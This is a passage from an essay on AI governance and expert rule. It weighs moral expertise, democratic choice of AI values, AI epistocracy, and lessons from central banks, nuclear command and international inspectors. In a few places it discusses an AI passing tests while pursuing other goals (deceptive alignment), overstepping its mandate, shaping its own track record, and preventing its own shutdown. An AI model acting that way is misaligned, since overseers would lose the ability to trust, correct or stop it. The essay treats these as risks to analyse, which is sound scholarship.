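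Another question is whether a young person's death is worse than an old person's. More than half of the people who die each year are over 65, while extinction would kill people of every age. If the average victim of extinction would lose 40 years of life and the average patient whom AI saved would gain 10, the delay saves 240 million × 40, or 9.6 billion, years of life. Even if earlier AI prevented all 600 million deaths, it would have to give each person an average of 16 more years, rather than 10, to match that. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, discuss a similar dispute about whether self-driving cars should protect the young at the expense of the old, and they regard both answers as reasonable. Somebody who thinks that every life counts equally can use the 40 per cent figure instead.

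Consent matters too. The calculation counts a death from cancer the same as a death caused by an AI system, but many people think killing is worse than failing to save. If a board gave double weight to deaths caused by its own approval, the 240 million would count as 480 million, and earlier AI would have to prevent 80 per cent of deaths to justify the risk. But patients who die waiting for treatment have not consented to the delay, and the board would be to blame for some of their deaths if its ban kept the treatment from them.

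The average also doesn't show how unlikely the delay is to help. In 97 cases out of 100, the delay makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and if earlier AI would have saved lives, those lives are lost. A cautious person might accept those deaths to protect against the other three cases, even if AI would have prevented half of all deaths and waiting would be worse on average. Board members' personal interests could also affect how long they were willing to wait, because a healthy 30-year-old will almost certainly survive a ten-year delay, but an 80-year-old probably won't.

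### Are there experts on morality?

Governments could try to fill this gap by appointing moral experts alongside the technical ones. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. Philosophers disagree about what such expertise consists of. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce compare accounts that treat the moral expert as an authority on what to believe, as a person skilled in acting well, or as a mixture of the two. They find no convincing reason to reduce moral expertise to just one of these.

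People who want to give AI systems good values have a reason to look for moral experts. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that humanity's moral record is poor enough that aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. In *Aligning with Ideal Values* (2025), Riesen and Boespflug propose anchoring AI in moral expertise rather than human preferences. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, class this proposal as epistocratic.

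Schuster and Kilov doubt that anything can be built on moral experts, because the experts disagree and outsiders cannot tell which of them are right. They describe MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. She rated possible responses to medical cases by how they bore on four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program could then predict her answers to new cases. But it needed a single answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about general principles as well as particular patients.

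Disagreement alone does not rule out expertise, since doctors disagree too. The stronger objection is that nobody can check the answers to moral questions. A laboratory can test a mole that two dermatologists disagree about, but no test will show whether one death caused by an AI system is as bad as two deaths from cancer. *Limitations of Computational Morality* raises the same objection to programs that copy the thinking of human moral experts, because there are no known correct answers to measure the programs against. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel asks who the moral expert is from whom AI should learn, and whether anybody can rank people by how moral they are. This problem does not arise for moral claims that almost everybody accepts, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun, but a board would not need an expert for those.

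Philosophers could still have a more modest role despite these objections. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, distinguishes strong moral experts, who know which moral view is correct and what follows from it, from weak ones, who know several views that might be correct and can reliably work out what each implies. He thinks moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. On the delay, a weak expert could show that counting future people makes waiting look far better, that counting years of life also favours waiting, and that counting only present people's lives, each equally, makes the choice close. She could also point out inconsistencies, such as ignoring future people when they count against AI but including them when they count in its favour. She could not say which view to adopt, so her role would be to advise.

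### Choosing an AI system's values

A settlement might also decide what values approved AI systems should follow. Steingrüber and Baum separate the technical problem of getting an AI system to obey norms from the problem of choosing the norms. Epistocratic approaches choose them by consulting philosophical theories or deferring to moral experts, while democratic approaches leave the choice to the people the system affects. Developers can use the same training methods with either approach, because either experts or the public could rate a model's answers or write the principles it is trained to follow.

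The case for a democratic approach starts from moral uncertainty. Reasonable people disagree about what is right and wrong, whether moral questions have a single correct answer, and how anyone could discover it. If developers could prove that their norms were correct, the proof would justify imposing them. Because they can't, Steingrüber and Baum say, imposing the norms needs another justification, and advocates of democracy hope to provide it by giving everyone affected a say.

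They doubt that authority is the main issue, since an AI system seldom gives its users orders. More often it restricts what they can do. Their example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. The people who chose those norms might then be coercing the user, and defenders of democracy could object that experts have no right to do this. Steingrüber and Baum say that the objection succeeds only if four conditions hold:

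1. An AI system's norms really can coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. An expert-led approach could neither prevent it nor justify it.

None of these is easy to establish. A user who can switch to another assistant, or buy the meat herself, is no more coerced than a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. Someone who is uncertain about morality may still be surer that coercion is wrong than she is of other moral claims, but she has to explain why. Democratic procedures depend on contested values too, such as the belief that every vote should count equally. If norms need everyone's agreement, people might agree on so little that the norms would hardly restrain an AI system.

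The condition that people are coerced is easier to meet under a worldwide settlement than in an open market. If a single consortium developed all advanced AI, as Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed, users who disliked its systems' values could not switch to an equally advanced rival. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that several systems with different values are always available. That conflicts with a main reason for centralising AI, that a single developer is easier to supervise than many. A licensing board could allow several developers, but if it imposed the same detailed rules on all of them, switching would not help.

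This objection matters less if the rules are narrow. A ban on helping people make biological weapons imposes a value that nearly everyone shares, so the board would hardly need a vote to justify it. The biology model that the board closed to the public is a harder case, because people disagree about how much medical research is worth losing to make an attack less likely.

### Calculating under moral uncertainty

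Defenders of expert choice also reply to the coercion argument that experts can justify a decision without knowing which moral theory is true. Steingrüber and Baum cite the rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A decision-maker assigns each moral theory a probability, scores how good each option is under each theory, weights those scores by the theories' probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest total.

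Suppose earlier AI would prevent half of the 600 million deaths during the ten-year delay. A theory that counts only people alive today then favours going ahead, because waiting saves 240 million expected lives but loses 300 million, a net loss of 60 million. A theory that also counts 100 billion future people favours waiting, because it saves 0.03 × 108 billion, or 3.24 billion, for a net gain of 2.94 billion. If the board thinks the first theory is 60 per cent likely and the second 40 per cent, the expected gain from waiting is 0.6 × (−60 million) + 0.4 × 2.94 billion, or 1.14 billion lives.

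In this example, the board would choose to wait if it gave the second theory any probability above 2 per cent, because that theory involves so many more lives. Someone who was 97 per cent sure that only people alive today matter would have to act against her own view. This may be the right way to handle uncertainty, or the rule may give too much power to any theory with large numbers. The calculation also works only if both theories measure value on the same scale, and a theory based on rights might not. The result depends on who chooses the probabilities too, since a board of strong longtermists would choose different ones from a board of doctors.

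The people who have to live with the decision could reasonably reject the rule itself. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this point about attempts to resolve conflicts between values by adopting a higher-level preference about how to resolve them. Such preferences are also values, so the same disagreement arises over them. Steingrüber and Baum note that a decision made under the rule is only as well justified as the rule.

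Combining moral views can also go wrong mathematically. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for aggregating moral views violates the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if every view prefers one option to another, the combined ranking should too. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are merged. A treatment can be better for both mild and severe cases and still have the worse overall record if doctors give it mostly to severe cases. A board that relied on such a method might adopt a policy that was worse than an alternative according to every moral theory it had considered. The paper doesn't show that all methods fail, but it gives a board reason to choose its method carefully.

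### Letting the public set the limit

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a purely expert-led approach and a purely democratic one may each be insufficient. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation for at least some uses of AI, along with safeguards against monopoly, but leave open which parts of the problem experts and the public should each handle. The division between facts and values suggests that, in a settlement, specialists could estimate the risk and the public or its representatives could decide how much is acceptable.

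Collecting many people's opinions would not be enough to do this. Schuster and Kilov discuss Delphi, a system trained on moral judgements from many ordinary people. It labelled genocide as wrong, but as "okay" if it created jobs. Better training might fix such errors, but if most people in a society share a prejudice, a system trained on their judgements is likely to reproduce it. Participants also do not know what policy the system will derive from their answers, so they cannot debate it first and are not really voting on it. Schuster and Kilov contrast this with a referendum on whether a history of drug abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. Voters can debate that rule beforehand and know what their votes will do, which gives the losers a reason to accept the result.

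A limit on risk might be simple enough for legislators or voters to set. They could decide, for example, to ban any training run with more than a one in ten thousand chance of killing a million people. They might change the figure after hearing from patients, from engineers and from philosophers who could explain what it implied. But if one member of the board put the risk of a particular run at one in a hundred thousand and another put it at one in fifty, the board would not know whether the run was allowed. The legislators would also have to decide whether to use the middle estimate or the highest. Using the highest would let the most worried member block almost anything, while using the middle one would allow runs that some of the specialists thought were far above the limit.

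## Would the objections still hold if the expert were an AI system?

If the technical board's members cannot agree whether a training run has a one in fifty or a one in a hundred thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, governments might want to ask an AI system instead. Suppose they replace the board's fifteen specialists with a system that has forecast better than any of them for several years, and give its rulings the same legal force. The system owns no shares in an AI company and can read every report the laboratories have filed. Some objections to expert rule may apply only to human experts.

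### Which objections depend on human rulers?

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines epistocracy as rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions, and AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to do so than any humans, alone or together. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule, but that a less familiar objection defeats every form of epistocracy.

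A defender of AI rule could answer some of the usual objections. The demographic objection is partly about unfairness between citizens. Under an AI ruler, all citizens would be equally powerless, so no group could complain of losing out to another, though people may still object to having no power.

Dahl's doubt that any guardians could know enough to rule also looks weaker. A system that met Donahue's definition would make correct decisions more often than anyone else, so it would presumably have more of the necessary knowledge, including knowledge of values.

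Aristotle's point that many people together may judge better than a few could still apply to an AI defined as outperforming any group of humans, because a mixed group of AI and people might do better than either alone. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time when it chooses between two options, and two panels of people are each right 80 per cent of the time. If all their errors are independent, a majority vote among the three would be right about 93 per cent of the time. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, the same vote would be right only about 96 per cent of the time, so it would be better to let the AI decide. The case for letting an AI rule alone therefore requires it to be far better than people.

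Estlund's objection to the expert/boss fallacy, the inference from expertise to authority, seems to apply unchanged to AI systems. If a computer program planned meals better than Brennan's sister-in-law, it would still have no right to lock his refrigerator. Someone could also accept that an AI system makes better decisions than any government but still reasonably deny that people must obey something nobody can hold responsible.

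### What a people could no longer achieve

Donahue's own objection, the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish instrumental reasons against expert choice, which concern its consequences, from non-instrumental reasons, which apply even if the consequences are good. Donahue's objection is closer to the second kind, because it applies even if the AI would decide correctly.

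Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, twenty years after campaigners in London formed a committee against it. During those years, people signed petitions, stopped buying sugar that enslaved people had grown, and argued for a ban until Parliament passed one. If an AI ruler had banned the trade in 1787, individual Britons could still have acted well, but Britain would not have corrected its own injustice.

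In the same example, British ships carried hundreds of thousands of Africans into slavery during those twenty years. It would be grotesque to tell those Africans that the delay was worthwhile because it let the British improve. A people's moral progress can hardly outweigh the lives of those they wrong while they are learning.

It is also unclear whose achievement a democratic decision is. Estlund describes democracy as "a particular pattern of subjection", in which each citizen is subject mostly to the combined wills of other people. Someone who voted against a reform, or never thought about it, did nothing to bring it about. Donahue's distinction between a people and its individual members helps, since a nation might achieve something that few of its citizens worked for.

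But the nation would have to act as a group in some meaningful sense. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people deliberate for months, with AI tools that merge many people's separate opinions into one statement. Members of an assembly come to see themselves as a group and take responsibility for its proposals. Revel and Pénigaud expect nothing similar from people whose opinions a machine has merged. An ordinary election may fall somewhere between the two, so democracy gives a people a chance at moral achievement but doesn't guarantee it.

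Donahue's objection has little force against a court or a central bank that decides a limited range of questions, because it concerns whether people have adequate opportunity to achieve things. Voters had no say when the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools in 1954, but Americans still had plenty to achieve. Parents and civil rights lawyers had worked for years to bring the cases, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act ten years later after mass protests.

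By the same reasoning, an AI with authority only over training runs would leave people free to correct most of their own injustices. But they would be giving up the choice of whether to build superintelligence, and for whose benefit, which may be the largest moral decision people ever face.

Preventing extinction matters more than this loss, if only because people can't achieve anything once they are extinct. But the comparison assumes that only an AI ruler could prevent the catastrophe. If governments could get most of the protection by enforcing a ban on large training runs, the case for an AI ruler would depend on the extra safety it added. Many people might accept handing power to an AI for ten years to cut the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but far fewer would accept doing so permanently.

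### Knowing that the machine is right

Donahue assumes an AI that decides better than any humans, but one can doubt that such an AI is possible. Innerarity (2024) argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* that algorithms need clarity and precision, while political decisions involve ambiguity and great uncertainty. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science determines which goal an AI system that governs a society should pursue. Neither point proves that AI could never judge politics better than people do, since people also have to cope with ambiguity and disagree about goals. But they do show that "more likely to be correct" is hard to define for a whole government, though easier for a forecast.

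Even if such a system existed, governments would have to recognise it, so the identification problem still applies. An AI is easier to examine than a human expert in one respect. Officials could test it on ten thousand old cases, or submit the same request twice and change only the applicant's nationality. A human specialist would not have time for the ten thousand cases and would notice the repeated request.

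*Finding the epistocrats* (2022) argues that epistocracy is impossible to implement because nobody can identify the politically competent. Part of the reason is that competence includes wanting to vote morally, which an exam cannot test for. An AI system might likewise give the right answers whenever it is tested and pursue some other goal the rest of the time. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment, and a perfect exam score would not rule it out.

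Examiners also need questions whose answers they know, but the AI would be appointed to answer questions they cannot. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a simple program can check every line of a proof that no human could have found. Nothing comparable can check a ruling that a new medicine justifies a one in a thousand risk of disaster. An AI system's long record on easier questions would be as weak a guide to its judgment about unprecedented training runs as a human expert's record would be to theirs.

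The objection from shared bias also applies to an AI system, because its builders choose what it learns from and which answers they reward. Revel and Pénigaud cite studies which found that language models reproduce social stereotypes, write more uniformly than people do and tend to lean left politically. Fixing one known leaning would not show that no others remained. Fifteen copies of one model would share nearly all their errors, so consulting them all would be little better than consulting one. The few hundred people who trained the system might also have more influence over its rulings than any member of the original board, even though nobody appointed them to that role.

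### Six tests for a limited role

Advocates of AI rule could propose giving an AI much less power than a whole government has. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent system with one constitutionally limited task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep every other power, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must renew it periodically. He assumes the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the failures he finds would remain even if developers had largely solved the alignment problem.

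Rost evaluates the arrangement on six dimensions, each of which he treats as a necessary condition and first tries out on an existing institution.

| Dimension | What it asks | Existing case | Result for the superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement meet a defensible standard for political authority, such as giving reasons citizens can assess? | An algorithm that judges consult in sentencing | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
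| Accountability | Can people see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it, restrict it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest and control it? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
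| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot, and stay within that scope? | National parliaments' power to object to EU proposals | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Does the wider system keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

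Rost calls a failure structural if it persists however the arrangement is implemented and gets worse as the gap in ability widens. Two of the four look manageable to him. One is that the system's scope might grow, because legislatures kept handing it new subjects after it did well on the first, because it acted beyond its mandate in a crisis and won approval afterwards, or because the boundaries of its subject were vague. An independent body that ruled on those boundaries could help. The other is that a single system is a single point of failure. Several systems that checked one another might address that, provided they did not share the same faults.

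The failure of legitimacy is harder to fix. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend, although the company that made it kept its method secret. Rost calls this kind of secrecy opacity, and publishing the method could fix it. Incomprehensibility is a different problem, because people could see every step of a superintelligent system's reasoning and still be unable to follow it. If political power requires reasons that citizens can assess, redesigning the institution would not provide them.

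Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible because he thinks its advantage would come from mental operations that humans cannot perform. That may be wrong, because a system could also outperform people by reading 100,000 laboratory reports overnight, and people could then check the ten reports that decided its ruling. Rost acknowledges that if the problem is only opacity, the legitimacy failure becomes a technical problem. Whether his objection holds therefore depends largely on which kind of advantage the system has.

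His argument about domination does not depend on whether people understand the system. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has the uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The usual remedy is to limit the ruler's mandate or replace the officials, but here the domination comes from the gap in ability between the system and the people it governs. A legal right to switch the system off does not protect people if the system can prevent them from using it.

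Rost also finds that safeguards which normally fail separately would fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her. But overseers can understand a superintelligent system's reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions only if they can evaluate it independently, so without that ability they would lose all three safeguards. Raz's account of authority allows people to follow directives that serve them well without understanding the reasoning. They would still need a track record to know that the directives serve them, and a system this capable could anticipate and shape the measures that make up that record.

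Rost considers the objection that he has assumed his conclusion by applying standards from democratic theory to something he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. That shows that not everything fails under the framework, but the legitimacy verdict still follows almost directly from his description of the system. His standard is also strict. A proposal is inadequate if it fails on any of the six dimensions, and he concedes that no existing unelected institution satisfies all six perfectly. A government choosing between a flawed AI role and a flawed human board would have to compare how badly each fails.

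### Advice that nobody refuses

Governments could keep their authority by asking the AI only for advice and making the decisions themselves. Wisconsin judges, for example, could consult COMPAS but could not let it determine a sentence. Rost thinks the distinction between advising and deciding holds when the gap in ability is modest, because the judges can still form their own view, but he doubts it would hold if the gap were much larger.

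Revel and Pénigaud argue that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation by a community of relative equals, who can withdraw it. If people believed that an adviser was superintelligent, they argue, this authorisation would become unconditional, "for who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" Citizens would then defer blindly and stop seeing themselves as people whose own claims count.

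Suppose an AI adviser tells a minister to refuse the drug company's training run. If she refuses and patients die waiting for the medicine, she can say she followed the best forecaster in the world. If she approves the run and it goes wrong, she will have ignored that forecaster. She therefore has a strong reason to agree every time, whatever she thinks, and after a few years her office may no longer employ anyone who could tell her that the adviser was mistaken. Brennan's definition of epistocracy requires a formal distribution of power, so this arrangement would not qualify. The MINT Lab profile *Sean Donahue* says that Donahue's research has led him to explore how rule by AI can arise in mundane circumstances through a lack of monitoring, which would describe the minister's office.

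Revel and Pénigaud reply that AI output can inform collective judgement without binding it. The tools they have in mind would draw out people's considered opinions and summarise where those opinions agree and differ. The public could treat the summary as a guide to possible directions, argue about it and reject it, while elected institutions kept the power to make binding decisions. They think using the same output to bind people would be "profoundly disempowering".

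This is a good account of how people should treat the advice, but it does not ensure that they will. Revel and Pénigaud worry that people rely too much on AI systems and give in to their suggestions. They add that errors might help, because people who have seen an AI invent facts are more likely to stay alert. If so, this protection would weaken as AI advisers made fewer errors.

The form of the advice may matter more than its legal status. If the adviser tells the minister only that the run has a one in two thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, she still has to decide whether the medicine justifies the risk, and voters can argue with her about it. If it tells her to refuse the run, it has already made that judgment for her, and she may not realize it.

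## Can limits, review and recall make expert power acceptable?

A minister who wants to keep that judgement for herself has to settle beforehand what her advisers may decide without her. Democracies have faced this problem with human experts for decades, and have given some of them considerable power over money, weapons and the inspection of other countries. This record is a better guide to an AI board than Plato's ship, because real voters and politicians have lived with the results.

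### Why governments shield central bankers

In most rich countries a committee of central bankers sets interest rates, and elected politicians cannot overrule it from one month to the next. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that the bankers' expertise is not enough to justify this. His reason is that an expert body could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians, and the public would still benefit from its knowledge. He repeats the point in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* and gives a better reason for independence: insulated officials can make promises that people believe.

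Suppose unions and employers expect prices to rise by 2 per cent next year and agree on wages to match. A government facing an election could cut interest rates and let prices rise by 5 per cent. Labour would become about 3 per cent cheaper in real terms, firms would hire more people, and the government might win. The next year the unions would expect 5 per cent inflation and demand wages to match, so the boom would end but the inflation would stay. Unions that anticipated this would demand 5 per cent from the start, and there would be no boom. The government does better if it hands control of interest rates to people who never stand for election and whose reputation depends on keeping inflation low. When Fox (2018), in *A Central Banker's Plea for Less Power*, asked why so many countries protect central bankers from politics, Tucker said that some of the reasons were not so good, but that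 this was the good one.

Tucker recognises that most of government has trouble keeping its promises, so the argument could justify handing nearly everything to officials. He therefore adds conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. A legislature should give a policy to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if seven things are true:

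1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. Elected politicians would struggle to commit themselves credibly to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and a community of experts exists outside the agency.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses, and its decisions will not shift the distribution of political power.
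6. The legislature can oversee the agency and can judge separately whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. Society can give officials enough esteem to keep them attached to the goal.

Tucker also wants a committee to decide by equal votes, with members who serve long, staggered terms and no single politician able to fill it with allies. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion, and it should not write criminal laws or impose ruinous fines. The legislature can always amend or repeal the arrangement. According to *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of the book, he expects politicians to plan how they will monitor the agency and to object publicly and explicitly if they decide it is failing.

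Central banks come closest to meeting these conditions when they set interest rates, because anyone can compare inflation with the target. They meet them less well when they try to prevent financial crises. Money and Banking points out that American law does not specify how resilient the financial system should be, that much of the relevant information belongs to individual banks, and that officials have to negotiate with foreign regulators in private. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insist that they cannot publish the condition of a bank, so nobody can hold them to account until it has failed. A body that inspects unreleased AI models would have the same difficulty.

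Central bank independence can also stop being justified. The economist Larry Summers told Tucker in 2017 that the usual argument for it loses its force when the main problem is too little inflation, and that central banks might no longer deserve independence in its current form. Tucker replied that politicians would have found it hard to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because it was unpopular with savers, who tend to vote. Whoever is right, the dispute shows why a lasting arrangement needs dates on which somebody has to make the case for it again.

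The commitment argument suits an AI treaty better than the argument from expertise. A government that has promised to respect a cap on training will want to relax it when its economy slows or when a rival seems to be ahead, and the other governments know this. They are more likely to keep the cap if the power to relax it belongs to people who gain nothing by relaxing it.

### What nuclear weapons do to democratic control

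A central bank that makes a mistake can usually correct it. Nuclear weapons are a harder case, and Dahl used them to show that technical knowledge does not settle moral questions. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren asks whether any democratic procedure could control them. Citizens might do so by electing and dismissing leaders, by organising in parties, unions and campaign groups, or by taking part directly, such as by voting in a referendum or refusing to fight. All three depend on people having enough information and counting as equals. The article distinguishes between conflicts with democracy caused by governments' choices of strategy and those caused by the weapons themselves.

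| Conflict with democracy | Why it arises | Could governments avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| One leader decides whether to launch | Retaliation may have to begin before enemy missiles land | Yes, by planning to retaliate days or weeks later, as India does |
| Voters cannot learn what leaders really intend | A threat works better if the enemy believes it | Yes, if they accept that merely possessing the weapons is enough to deter |
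| Secrecy about costs, accidents and plans | Governments want to protect the arsenal and stop other countries from copying it | Largely, by keeping only specific technical details secret |
| Nobody can reverse a nuclear war or call those who began it to account | It happens within minutes and may destroy courts, parliaments and voters | No |
| People everywhere bear the danger, but only citizens of the nuclear states have any say | Fallout and famine cross borders | Not while separate states own the weapons |

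Governments give a single leader power over nuclear weapons partly out of a wish to be democratic. They want an elected person to order any retaliation, but that person might die in the first strike, so the order has to come within minutes, with no time to consult anybody. This doesn't justify leaving every use of the weapons to one person. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use them first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to consult some members of the legislature.

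Governments rarely take the more democratic options, because nobody can measure how much secrecy or speed deterrence needs, and too little could lead to national destruction. Van Buuren reports that American nuclear documents stay secret for an average of 57 years, and that officials have used secrecy to hide accidents and understate costs. An AI board would face the same temptation, because it could claim that almost any restriction had prevented a catastrophe.

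The board would have less excuse than a president, however. Training a very large model takes weeks or months, and developers plan it long before, so others usually have time to examine the request. A treaty could also give every region seats on the bodies that oversee the board, which no nuclear state does for the people its weapons endanger. But one of the unavoidable conflicts remains, because no one can hold the board to account if it wrongly approves a training run that ends civilisation. If it wrongly refuses a run, the developer can apply again, though patients may have died in the meantime.

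### Climate scientists and nuclear inspectors

International bodies have given governments a say over experts at different points. The scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assess published research in reports that run to thousands of pages. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, while the scientists check that it still agrees with the full report. This makes it awkward for governments to disown the findings later, but it also lets them remove material they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they removed several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary, although the charts stayed in the full report.

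Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. They use set quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly enough to make a bomb. Governments do not negotiate the wording of the inspectors' findings. The agency's Director General reports to a board of 35 states, which votes on whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer it to the UN Security Council. In June 2025, 19 of those states voted to find Iran in breach, three voted against, and most of the rest abstained.

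The IPCC's member governments can therefore influence how scientists word their most widely read conclusions, whereas the nuclear agency's member states decide what to do about the inspectors' conclusions. The nuclear model is better for an AI board. A minister who can edit a risk estimate can make an unwelcome decision look easy, but one who can only reject the estimate has to explain why. Neither arrangement makes governments listen to the experts. In March 2003 the inspectors told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

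Inspectors can easily count the operations used in training, much as they can weigh plutonium. But there is no agreed unit for measuring the "worrying abilities" that would let officials pause a run under MIRI's draft treaty.

### Expert rule within set bounds

Anne Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends giving experts more power than this. In a limited epistocracy, an institution with expertise in a subject such as medicine or climate science issues binding orders on that subject only. Its authority comes from its knowledge, and elected officials do not have to approve its orders. Jeffrey suggests, for example, that the United States could merge its weather service with its disaster agency, so that a forecast of a dangerous hurricane would trigger emergency powers without waiting for a governor or the president.

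She takes seriously the complaint that people would have no way to object. They would have to obey the institution and also believe it, because it knows best, so any protest would look irrational. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, some people kept to traditional healing and burial practices that spread the disease. The authorities dismissed their objections as unreasonable. Many refused to comply, and the virus continued to spread.

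Jeffrey would restrict the form of the orders. An expert institution should offer people several ways to comply, including at least one they can take willingly without giving up their reasonable fundamental commitments. She compares this to a mother who researches sleep and lets her son choose between going to bed at ten and staying up later but taking a nap after school. An order to evacuate or pay a fine would fail this test if people whose religion kept them at home could not afford the fine.

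This would improve the rule that closed the biology model to the man with a rare disease. The board could let him submit his questions through a hospital with permission to use the model, or let him apply for supervised access himself. Either route would keep the model away from somebody planning an attack. Options work less well for the largest decisions. If one laboratory builds a superintelligence, everyone else lives with the consequences, so people cannot each pick the option that suits their values.

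Jeffrey's account of where the authority comes from is weaker. She says that outsiders rarely dispute who the experts are in fields such as medicine. That is true enough of medicine, but not of AI catastrophe. Her main example of a real expert institution with such power is the World Trade Organization, which ruled on the European Union's ban on seal products. But the countries concerned had joined the organisation and accepted its dispute procedure, and the ruling depended largely on whether public moral concern for seals could justify the ban. Expertise in trade does not explain why they should obey. A treaty can adopt her rule about options without accepting her claim that knowledge alone gives experts the right to make the final decision.

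### A power to block

Brennan's council of citizens who had passed an exam would have less power in one respect, because it could strike down laws but not make them. If it wrongly struck down a new law, the country would keep the laws it had before, which is often tolerable.

The safety of an expert veto over AI depends on what the experts can block. If they could veto a cap on training, companies would be free to train whatever they liked. If they could veto only training runs, a wrong decision would deprive the world of a useful system but would not expose it to a dangerous one. The technical board uses this safer kind of veto when it refuses a training run, but if it wrongly grants an exception, it could allow a dangerous system.

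Governments could therefore let the board refuse runs but not approve them alone. A run above the cap would need the consent of both the board and an assembly of the signatories. If the board wrongly approved dangerous runs 10 per cent of the time and the assembly 20 per cent, and their errors were independent, both would approve a dangerous run only 2 per cent of the time. But if they refused safe and valuable runs at the same rates, only 72 per cent of those runs (0.9 × 0.8) would be approved, compared with 90 per cent under the board alone.

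The *Statement on Superintelligence* has the same structure, calling for both scientific consensus and public support before anyone lifts a ban. If the treaty lists the grounds on which the board may refuse, and a court can check that the board kept to them, the arrangement also answers part of Vandamme's complaint that a council could block things for any reason it liked.

### What elections already do

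Governments may not need a separate expert body. In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick describe two ways well-designed elections could do the same job and avoid the usual objections to epistocracy.

Incentives can make legislators decide better than ordinary citizens, even if everybody starts out equally able. A legislator's vote is far more likely to decide a law than a citizen's vote in a referendum, so she has a stronger reason to study the question. She also loses her job if voters dislike the results, so she has a reason to use what she learns for their benefit. Neither incentive is enough alone. For example, a powerful person who never faces voters may serve herself. Voters can also replace poor performers with better ones, so over many elections legislators should make fewer and smaller mistakes.

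Landa and Pevnick also use repeated elections to answer the demographic objection. If educated politicians share a bias that leads to worse results, voters will notice and elect someone else. Nobody has to agree beforehand on who the experts are, and no group holds power permanently. Landa and Pevnick do not claim that existing democracies work this well, and they say much depends on rules such as how candidates raise money.

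Voters can do this, they argue, because it is easier to judge outcomes than policies. People can see whether there have been terrorist attacks without knowing how to prevent them. That is a good argument for electing the people who run schools or the economy, but it is weaker for rare catastrophes. If a government approves a training run with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, then 99 times out of 100 voters see only the benefits and have reason to re-elect it, so elections would reward recklessness until it was too late to prevent a disaster. If ten governments each approved one such run, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10 per cent.

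Elections are still useful for decisions whose effects people can feel, such as who benefits from licensed systems and how long patients wait. For rare dangers, someone needs to tell politicians the odds beforehand and publish them, so that voters can punish a reckless decision even when it turns out well.

### Panels of ordinary citizens

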